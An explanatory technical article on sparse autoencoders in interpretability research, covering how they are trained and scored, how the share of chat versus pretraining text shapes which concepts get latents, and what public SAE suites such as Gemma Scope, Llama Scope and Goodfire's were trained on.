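# Chat and pretraining text in the training data of sparse autoencoders

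## Sparse autoencoders, chat models and the two kinds of training text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to split the internal activity of a language model into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors, and ideally it stands for one concept, such as Python code or mathematical notation. The method became popular in 2023 and is now a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

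To train an SAE, researchers run a large body of text through a language model, record its internal vectors, and fit the SAE to them. If a concept never comes up in that text, training won't push the SAE to assign it a direction, even if the concept matters to the model elsewhere. Most public SAEs are trained on web pages, books and code, the same sort of text that language models are first trained on. But people often use these SAEs to study chat assistants, which work in conversations. Since 2024, several groups have measured how much this mismatch hurts the SAEs' performance.

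### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds one vector for each token. The vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token. Each layer then adds two things to it: a contribution from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a contribution from a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work on the token at position i as

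x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a residual-stream activation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. The vector at the end of a question must therefore contain the information that determines the first word of the answer.

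Single coordinates of such a vector seldom mean anything by themselves. A common hypothesis is that the model stores concepts as directions, and that it can fit in far more directions than it has coordinates as long as only a few concepts occur at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. For an activation x with n coordinates it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

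The first line, the encoder, turns x into a list f(x) of M numbers, most of them zero. The second line, the decoder, computes x̂ as a fixed offset plus a sum of the columns of W_dec, weighted by those numbers. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space. M is much larger than n, ranging from about 16,000 to about a million in the SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and it has a direction and an activation on each token. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because a direction that the SAE has learned need not match a concept that the model uses.

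Training lowers a loss with two terms:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on f(x))

The squared error term encourages accurate reconstruction, while the penalty encourages the use of few latents. The coefficient λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the squared error.

The function σ makes the list sparse and has several versions. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and early SAEs paired it with a penalty on the sum of the activations. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero, which fixes the number of active latents without a separate penalty. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU sets entries below a learned positive threshold to zero, leaves the rest unchanged, and is trained with a penalty on the number of active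 latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

In a toy example, activations have two coordinates, and the dictionary has four latents that point right, left, up and down, with no offsets. For the activation (3, 1), the encoder computes scores of 3, −3, 1 and −1. ReLU keeps the 3 and the 1, so the decoder reconstructs (3, 1) exactly with two active latents. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 keeps only the 3, so the reconstruction is (3, 0), with one active latent and a squared error of 1. If the loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent, it is 2λ for the exact reconstruction and 1 + λ for the sparser one. The sparser reconstruction therefore has the lower loss when λ exceeds 1.

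### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. Explained variance is 1 minus FVU.

Suppose the toy dictionary, with its threshold at 2, processes four tokens whose activations are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 10 from it. The SAE uses one latent per token and reconstructs each activation with a squared error of 1, so its L0 is 1, its FVU is 0.1 and its explained variance is 90%. The reconstruction loses the vertical coordinate entirely, even though 90% sounds respectable. If the model used that coordinate to represent an upcoming refusal, nobody working from this dictionary's latents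 would find out.

Delta loss instead measures damage to the model's predictions. Researchers replace x with x̂ during the model's computation and measure how much its next-token loss rises. If the loss goes from 2.50 to 2.62, the delta loss is 0.12. Some papers report "loss recovered", which compares that rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero. This comparison is generous to the SAE because zeroing the activations can raise the loss so much. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) report that the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct has a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 when one middle layer's activations are set to zero. On that scale, an SAE that added 0.10 to the loss would still score almost 99%. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic.

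All these scores depend on the text and model used in the test. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) computes L0 and loss recovered on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only SAEBench's unlearning metric requires chat models. A good SAEBench result is therefore weak evidence about how a dictionary performs on conversations.

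### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It has learned to predict the next token of web pages, books, code and similar documents. Given a question, it may answer or may continue with more questions, as a web page might. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further. They usually fine-tune it on example instructions with good answers, then adjust it toward the answers people prefer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback or a simpler method called direct preference optimization. The chat model follows instructions and, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes, refuses requests that break its developer's safety policies.

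This further training changes the model's weights but usually not its architecture. The activations of a base model and its chat version therefore have the same number of coordinates, so an SAE trained on one will run on the other unmodified, though not necessarily well. The distinction between base and chat models is also not always clear. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Drift* that the base models of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had already trained on a substantial amount of conversation.

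A chat model, like a base model, continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that software converts a conversation into one such sequence and inserts special tokens to show who is speaking. The fixed pattern of these special tokens is the chat template. Templates differ between models, even between chat models built from the same base, and can change from one generation to the next. For example, Gemma 4 replaced the special tokens used by earlier Gemma models, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

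Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the older pattern, using a question about Cramer's Rule as an example. With a possible answer added, the sequence divides as follows.

| Stretch of the sequence, in order | Kind |
|---|---|
| Start-of-turn marker, the word "user", line break | Template tokens |
| What is Cramer's Rule? | User text |
| End-of-turn marker, line break, start-of-turn marker, the word "model", line break | Template tokens |
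| A formula that solves systems of linear equations with determinants. | Rollout |
| End-of-turn marker | Template token |

The markers in the middle end the user's turn and begin the model's. Hugging Face warns that without the markers that begin the model's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

A rollout is a response that a model has generated. It is on-policy if it came from the model that the researcher is studying. A public collection such as LMSYS-Chat-1M contains responses from many models, so whichever model a researcher studies, most of the responses came from other models. To get on-policy text, researchers take only the users' prompts from such a collection and generate new responses with the model they are studying. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*.

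### What a transcript has that a web page lacks

Chat and pretraining text differ most obviously in their markers. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes one special token that separates documents in training and a different pair that opens and closes each chat turn, and says that its base models have not learned the chat template. User text consists largely of requests, including many that nobody would publish on a website. The rollout is in the assistant's voice, with first-person explanations, offers, caveats and apologies that are uncommon elsewhere. The web also has many questions and answers, in forums, interviews and advice columns, so a dictionary built from web text should still contain something useful for chat.

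Web text does not supply the template tokens that come between a user's message and the model's reply. At these tokens, the model has the full request in its context but has not begun its reply. The tokens are the same in every conversation, but their activations differ. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports, for several model families, that a linear classifier can tell harmful from harmless content by the activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that 40% of the latents specific to the chat model fire mainly on template tokens. A transcript may run to hundreds of tokens and have only a handful of these, so an SAE can handle them badly and still have a low average error.

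Transcripts also complicate the scoring, because developers typically train a chat model to predict the assistant's words and not the user's. Kissane and colleagues observe that this makes the model's loss on user text hard to interpret, so they evaluated their SAEs separately on user prompts and on rollouts. A single delta loss for "chat data" may not show which part of the conversation it came from.

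### Which model, and which text

Anyone who trains an SAE chooses separately which model supplies the activations and which text to run through it. Each choice has two main options, which gives four kinds of dictionary.

| | Web text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Concepts in ordinary documents, as the model represents them after pretraining | Concepts in conversations, without the behaviour that chat training adds |
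| **Chat model** | Concepts in ordinary documents, with any changes that chat training made to them | Conversations as the assistant itself processes them |

"A chat SAE" could mean a dictionary trained on a chat model or one trained on chat text, so the two choices are easy to confuse. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on base and chat models with the same web text, and concluded in their post's title that SAEs usually transfer between the models. Their follow-up a few months later, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), is compatible with that result because its main comparison kept the chat model fixed and changed the text. A dictionary can transfer between models and still depend heavily on the text the model was processing, and the follow-up warns readers not to confuse the two comparisons. For one small Qwen model, it also includes a dictionary for each of the four combinations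 of base or chat model and pretraining or chat text.

Some studies do not fit a single combination of model and training text. For their chat-model SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in Gemma's chat template as user messages, so the model received some of the markers of a conversation but no actual dialogue. Minder and colleagues trained one shared dictionary on the activations of both the base and chat models, using a mixture of web and chat text.

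Researchers face the same two choices when they test a dictionary. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on base models with web text, then measured their FVU in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on chat text, and the chat model on chat text. Comparing the first two settings shows how much of the extra error comes from the new text, and comparing the last two shows how much comes from the new model. A study that compares only the first and last settings cannot separate these effects. Many apparent disagreements in this literature shrink once one checks whether the text or the model changed, and whether it changed in training or only in the test.

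Reconstruction scores, as the toy dictionary showed, can look healthy while a particular concept is missing. A sharper test needs a direction that matters to an assistant and that researchers can find without an SAE, and the refusal direction is the best-known candidate. It is the mean of a chat model's activations on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, at a template token just after the request. Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open chat models that this single direction mediates refusal: without it the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and with it added they refused harmless ones. (More recent work, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although they have similar effects when researchers steer a model with them.)

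Base models do not refuse in this way, and web pages contain no template tokens where an assistant might be about to refuse. Refusal is therefore a hard case for the dictionaries most people have available, and a concrete test of whether a dictionary trained without any conversations represents what an assistant does in one.

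## How the share of chat text decides which concepts get a latent

An SAE has a fixed number of latents, far fewer than the number of concepts a language model represents, so some concepts don't get a latent. Which concepts get one depends largely on how often each appears in the SAE's training text, and therefore on how much of that text is chat.

Let α be the chat share, the fraction of the SAE's training tokens that come from chat data. If L_web and L_chat are the SAE's average losses per token on the two kinds of text, training minimises

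L(α) = (1 − α) · L_web + α · L_chat

A concept that occurs on a fraction p_web of web tokens and p_chat of chat tokens has this frequency in the mixture:

p(α) = (1 − α) · p_web + α · p_chat

At α = 0 the chat term disappears, and errors on conversations no longer count.

To get from the loss to single concepts, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of sharing out latents. They assume that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts lie at right angles to each other, so their errors simply add up. In the simplest case a concept is either absent or present with strength 1. Whenever a concept without a latent occurs, the SAE misses it, at a cost of 1 in squared error. With a latent, the error is zero but the SAE incurs the sparsity penalty λ. The latent for concept i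 therefore lowers the average loss by

pᵢ · (1 − λ)

and the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent concepts.

Real concepts differ in strength as well as frequency. If a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation, and the penalty is λ per active latent, its latent lowers the loss by p(α) · (s² − λ) per token on average. The concept gets a latent if this reduction is larger than that of the least useful latent the dictionary would otherwise keep. More chat text helps a concept that is more common in chat than on the web, unless s² is below λ. This was the case for the vertical coordinate in the earlier toy dictionary once λ exceeded 1.

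### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chat model represents the concept "a harmful request has just ended", which is active on 5 in 10,000 chat tokens but only 5 in 100 million web tokens. A researcher trains an SAE on 400 million tokens.

| Chat share α | Chat tokens | Times the concept occurs | Frequency in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 1 in 20 million |
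| 0.1% | 400,000 | about 220 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 1% | 4 million | about 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2% | 8 million | about 4,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 40 million | about 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100% | 400 million | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If a concept of this strength needs a frequency of 1 in 100,000 to get a latent, a chat share of about 2% is enough. The first 2% makes the concept 200 times more frequent, and raising the share from 2% to 100% makes it only another 50 times more frequent. A concept that occurs only in web text loses 2% of its frequency at α = 2%, so it keeps its latent unless it was already very close to the threshold.

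The share of chat text needed for a concept to get a latent depends on how common the concept is in chat. A concept ten times rarer there would need a chat share of about 20%. One a hundred times rarer would miss the threshold even if the SAE trained only on chat, and only a larger dictionary could include it.

### The measured relation between frequency and dictionary size

The best evidence on where the threshold lies comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model was the finished chat version, but the SAEs' training text closely resembled its pretraining data.

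To look for a concept, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude explained each latent from the text that activated it, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. The 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

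They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the training text. The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, but the pattern was similar in all four categories. Frequent concepts nearly always had a latent, rare ones usually didn't, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

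A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. A latent counts as alive if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million alive. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided, rising in an S-shape as frequency increased. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion alive latents.

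Applied to the invented concept above, the rule gives an exchange rate between dictionary size and chat share.

| Alive latents | Frequency for an even chance | Chat share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 in 16,384 | about 12% |
| 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 | about 6% |
| 131,072 | 1 in 131,072 | about 1.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 0.2% |
| 20 million | 1 in 20 million | 0% |

These shares are rough guides at best. The rule comes from one model, and the upper rows extend it to dictionaries far smaller than any that Templeton and colleagues tested. The rule also counts mentions of a word, which may not match how often the model uses the concept. Finally, each share gives only an even chance of a latent, so anyone who needs a particular one will need a larger share.

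A more basic problem is that Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Sonnet's own mattered, because the two texts were so similar that the frequencies were correlated. If the frequency in the model's pretraining text is what matters, changing the SAE's text would do little. Settling this requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's text, as the refusal experiment does.

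Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, made a comparison of that kind for physics. They started with a 16,384-latent SAE trained on the activations of Google's Gemma 2B on web pages. Using a small sample of physics papers as a query, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text from the same web collection. They fine-tuned one copy of the SAE on this selection and another on the whole collection. At the same L0, the copy fine-tuned on the physics selection had latents associated with many more of the rare words in physics papers, often technical terms. Both copies had the same language model and dictionary size, so the SAE's own training text affects which words get latents.

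### What the simple account leaves out

The threshold argument treats concepts as independent, but in conversations they often aren't. For example, whenever a harmful request has just ended, a request has just ended. *Sparse but Wrong* works through a case in which one concept occurs alone on 40% of tokens, together with a second on another 40%, and not at all on the rest. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent at a time. A latent that points exactly along the first concept fails to reconstruct the second whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the latent toward the second concept, with six parts of the first to four of the second, lowers the error to about 0.15, so the dictionary with the lower loss contains a blend of the two. With a small chat share, an SAE could similarly learn a latent for the end of any request, tilted somewhat toward harm, instead of a clean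 latent for the end of harmful ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) point out in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no SAE can separate two concepts that always occur together in its training text. So the mix of conversations within the chat data matters too. If every conversation contained a harmful request, "a request has just ended" and "a harmful request has just ended" would always occur together, and the SAE would need harmless conversations to separate them.

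Peng and colleagues also prove a version of the frequency argument without assuming that concepts lie at right angles. An SAE with m latents is guaranteed to recover a concept if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the concepts ranked below the m-th. This condition is stricter than being among the m most frequent, because rare concepts without latents add error that can obscure the others. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees, so the real threshold is probably lower.

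Chance also affects which concepts get a latent. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared 55% to 83% of their latents, with the lowest overlap in the largest dictionaries. SAEs trained on different text collections shared 6% to 29%. The text evidently matters more than the starting point, but a concept near the threshold may get a latent in one training run and not in another.

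Peng and colleagues found more overlap, 26% to 59%, between SAEs trained on different collections. Their figures aren't directly comparable, because they studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and matched latents by a different method. Concepts that were frequent in both collections were the most likely to have a latent in both SAEs, as expected from the frequency argument.

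A concept also has to occur often enough in absolute terms for training to find a good direction for it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text. Even 5 million tokens gave reconstructions close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, but the individual latents needed much more data to become stable. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens closely matched a latent from the 500-million-token run, and only 29% did at 50 million tokens. In the worked example, a 2% chat share amounts to 8 million chat tokens. Scores on conversations might therefore look good well before the chat-specific latents are reliable.

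### A wider dictionary or more chat text

If the threshold argument is right, a dictionary could gain a missing concept either from more latents, which leave room for less useful ones, or from more training text in which the concept is common.

Adding latents doesn't require knowing in advance which concepts are missing. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries with no counterpart near the same place in the smallest. But the computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If each concept has to appear some fixed number of times during training, the amount of training text must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, so ten times as many latents would take about a hundred times the computation. In the worked example, reaching the harmful-request concept without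 any chat text means going from about 100,000 alive latents to 20 million, which by this estimate multiplies the computation by 40,000, whereas a 2% chat share reaches it with no extra computation.

Extra latents may also go to concepts the SAE already covers. Michaud and colleagues consider concepts that vary continuously, such as position on a circle, rather than being present or absent. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents for a common concept of this kind, each covering a small arc. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts, because a single continuous concept took up most of the other latents. They leave open whether this happens in real language models. On artificial data where the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss and the problem went away.

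Adding chat text takes far fewer resources, but researchers have to know which kind to add. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers had some success with this approach when they oversampled synthetic text about bioweapons, a rare topic, and got more latents on it. Muhamed and colleagues needed a sample of only 9,200 tokens to find their physics text, and the resulting SAE also did better on physics questions written as instructions, a format that its training had not targeted.

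A researcher with few conversations could probably still raise the chat share by going through them several times. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov report in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that an SAE's quality depends mainly on how many different activations it trains on, and that beyond a fairly early point, replaying old activations works about as well as collecting new ones. Repetition has limits, though. Muhamed and colleagues found that repeated passes over their tiny initial sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on physics instructions, apparently because the SAE had adapted to the format of the papers.

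### The costs of too much chat text

Chat tokens take the place of other text, so a chat share of α multiplies the frequency of a concept that occurs only in web text by 1 − α. If the threshold for getting a latent stays at 1 in 100,000 tokens, web-only concepts rarer than 1 in 50,000 web tokens get no latent at a chat share of 50%, and those rarer than 1 in 10,000 get none at 90%. The actual losses should be smaller, since people ask chat assistants about much of what is on the web.

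Ghosh and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they changed how they selected activations from web text. They trained one set of SAEs on a random sample and another on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, which gives unusual activations more weight. The second set's latents were easier to describe in words in 79% of the comparisons, but those SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well.

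Too much chat text can also make a dictionary divide concepts too finely. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described how concepts split into more latents as dictionaries grow, which is called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Narrowing the training text should have a similar effect to adding latents, because both give the dictionary more latents for each subject in the text.

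A split can lower the loss by reducing the sparsity penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the dictionary already has one latent for "a harmful request has just ended" and another for weapons, that both concepts have strength 1, and that λ is 0.3. When someone asks for help with a weapon, both latents fire and the penalty is 0.6. A single latent for the combination would reconstruct the same activation at a penalty of 0.3. If a tenth of harmful requests involve weapons, the combination occurs on 1 in 20,000 tokens when all the text is chat, and its latent lowers the loss by 0.000015 per token. A latent for an ordinary concept at the threshold of 1 in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.000007, so the combination would displace it. At a chat share of 2%, the combination is 50 times rarer, and its latent would lower the loss by less than the ordinary concept's does.

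Splitting makes it harder to detect harmful requests with a single latent. The general latent may remain in the dictionary but stop firing on the most common cases, which more specific latents now cover. Peng and colleagues saw this with a latent for words beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent covered most of the rest. A general refusal latent with the same problem would miss the most common kinds of harmful request.

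The damage may be reversible. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the general "a" latent recovered in the largest dictionaries, and the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at once. They suspect that splitting comes mainly from too strict a sparsity setting. If they are right, researchers who train on a lot of chat text could avoid some splitting by allowing more latents to be active at once (a higher L0).

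Nobody appears to have measured where the benefits of extra chat text stop outweighing these drawbacks. That would take a controlled sweep of otherwise identical SAEs, trained on, say, 0%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% chat and each tested on both kinds of text. A search for such a sweep from 2025 or 2026 found none. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of web text and how they sampled it. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer by training SAEs for chat models, but it varied how the training text was packed. The usual practice joins unrelated texts into long blocks, which lets the model's attention carry information from one text into the next. Processing the texts one at a time, without mixing their contexts, reduced the SAE's log-scaled reconstruction error from 5.20 to 0.65. Packing can evidently make a large difference by itself, so a sweep of the chat share would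 have to keep it constant.

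## What Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and later suites were trained on

Nobody has run such a sweep, but the SAEs that researchers can download already cover most of the range, from those trained on no conversations to those trained only on conversations. Most come in suites, which are sets of SAEs that one team trained with the same recipe. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models, and He, Shu and colleagues followed with Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Neither team included conversations in the training text.

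Later teams chose different kinds of training text. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an SAE trained only on conversations. McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 on pretraining text first, then on conversations. In 2026, two groups at Alibaba returned to pretraining text: the Qwen Team in *Qwen-Scope*, and He, Wang and colleagues in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. One developer trained the *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* on a mix of both. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

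| Suite | Model activated | Text | Chat share | Tokens per SAE | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, main release | Gemma 2 base models, 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 1's pretraining distribution | 0% | 4 to 16 billion | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Gemma Scope, chat-model SAEs | Gemma 2 9B chat model | The same kind of documents in a chat template | 0% | 4 or 8 billion | 16,000 or 131,000 |
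| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B base model | SlimPajama | 0% | — | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 chat models | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100% | — | — |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 base models, then chat models, 270M to 27B | Gemma 3's pretraining distribution, then Gemma's own rollouts | 0%, then 100% | — | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | Six Qwen base models and one chat model | Qwen's pretraining text | None added | 0.5 billion | 32,000 to 128,000 |
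| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | FineWeb-Edu | 0% | Up to 9 billion | 16,000 or 65,000 (1.7B model) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think SAEs | OLMo 3 7B Think | Dolma sample and Dolci instruction data | Mixed | — | — |

A chat share of 0% means that the team added no conversations, though the web text may still contain some dialogue.

### The two suites of 2024

To train Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and all other sizes on 8 billion. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, which helps explain why people who study chat models so often reuse SAEs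 trained for another purpose.

Lieberum and colleagues measured the delta loss of their SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and got the worst result on Europarl, which is multilingual. They suspect this is because their training text was mostly English. By the same reasoning, the SAEs should also perform poorly on anything specific to conversations.

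He, Shu and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs on SlimPajama, a public dataset, and kept the proportions of its subsets, including web crawls, GitHub code, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. They trained 256 SAEs, in two sizes at four places in each of the model's 32 layers. The question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange are probably the closest this text comes to a conversation with an assistant, but they have no template tokens, and few of the answers would resemble an assistant's refusal.

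SlimPajama is public, so anyone can count how often a concept occurs in it and estimate whether a Llama Scope dictionary was large enough to include a feature for that concept. For Gemma Scope, outsiders can only guess, because Gemma's pretraining text is private.

### Web pages in a chat template

Gemma Scope also includes a few SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at three of its 42 layers. Their training text contained no conversations. Lieberum and colleagues used the same pretraining documents as before and put each one in place of the user's message, between the tokens that open the user's turn and those that introduce the model's reply. The sequence ended there, without a reply.

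They then trained the SAEs on the activations at every position except the opening user tokens, which they left out because the activations there are much larger than elsewhere and are the same for every document. They kept the tokens after the document, so the SAEs were also trained on the positions between a user's message and the model's reply.

Gemma's template has about five tokens between a user's message and the reply. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens would have received about 40 million activations from these positions. But the message before them was always a web page or similar document, as if a user had pasted in an article without asking anything. The model might have been about to summarize it or ask what the user wanted, but it would seldom have been about to refuse, because few of these documents contain harmful requests. The SAEs also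 received no activations from an assistant's replies.

The wrapped-document recipe makes more sense as a controlled comparison. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to know how SAEs trained on a base model differ from SAEs trained on its chat version, and using the same documents for both kept the text nearly constant. (The web text in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* also has chat formatting, which narrows the difference between its two training sets.) Lieberum and colleagues found that the base-model SAEs did almost as well as the chat-model ones by one measure, and suggested fine-tuning on chat interactions for anyone who needed lower error. By 2025 the team considered the recipe possibly sub-optimal, and did not use it again for Gemma Scope 2.

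### Gemma Scope 2: one text after the other

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, and every SAE for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model. McDougall and colleagues made each pair in two stages:

1. They trained an SAE on the base model's activations, using text from Gemma 3's pretraining distribution.
2. They copied that SAE and fine-tuned the copy on the chat model's activations, using conversations.

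The conversations paired users' prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant's oasst1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with on-policy replies from the corresponding Gemma model. Starting from the base-model SAE made training converge faster than starting from scratch, and it lets researchers compare the two dictionaries directly. The team also cites earlier experiments in which most latents carried over from base to chat models without resampling.

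Gemma Scope 2 trained its chat-model SAEs in two stages, so the recipe has no single chat share. When web text and chat are blended, training continues to reinforce the latent for a concept that occurs only in web text. In the second stage of Gemma Scope 2, that concept no longer occurs. Its latent gets almost no training signal if it never fires in conversations, and fine-tuning may leave it unchanged. If it does fire, fine-tuning can shift it toward something more useful for conversations. The number of web concepts a chat-model SAE keeps probably depends on the length of the second stage.

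The technical paper's account of training, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* and the model card by McDougall and colleagues for the 4B chat model give no token count for either stage. A rough calculation suggests that the second stage was much shorter, unless the team repeated data or drew several replies per prompt. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations, so a single pass using one prompt from each would come to about 500 million tokens, assuming 500 tokens per exchange. That is an eighth of what the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on.

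The two stages also differ in both model and text, so either change could explain a latent that appears only in the chat-model SAE. Separating the two effects would require another SAE, such as one fine-tuned on the base model's activations on the same conversations.

Comparing Gemma Scope 2 with the original Gemma Scope is harder still. Google DeepMind used a newer model, changed the sparsity penalty and added a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own. It notes that this loss helps to prevent general latents from failing to activate on cases that more specific ones pick up, the problem that Peng and colleagues saw with words beginning with "a". Any of these changes could account for an improvement on chat tasks between the suites.

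### Goodfire: conversations only

Goodfire built its first SAE for a chat interface that let people adjust the behaviour of Llama 3 8B by turning latents up or down. It trained the SAE on the chat model's activations at layer 19, using LMSYS-Chat-1M. It later used the same dataset to train the SAEs it released for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. LMSYS-Chat-1M dates from 2023, before Llama 3 existed, so all its replies are off-policy for these models.

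Goodfire first tried training SAEs on a non-chat model, or on web pages from the FineWeb dataset. These SAEs had interesting latents that "didn't transfer as well to chat applications". The company guesses that many of the latents that affect a chat model's behaviour fire on template tokens, for instance a latent indicating that the reply should have a certain style. Training without conversations would miss these latents.

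Goodfire also blended chat and instruction data with web text. The resulting latents were more diverse, and many were interpretable, but far more of them were dead or rarely fired. They also seemed much less suitable for changing the model's behaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that a small chat share is enough. Goodfire suggests that a more varied blend of the same total size has fewer examples of each concept, so each latent gets less training. It also suggests that a latent becomes interpretable before it becomes accurate enough for interventions. If so, a blend needs more tokens overall, and Goodfire expected blends to do better with larger training runs. It gives no numbers for any of these comparisons, and its judgement about interventions is a qualitative impression.

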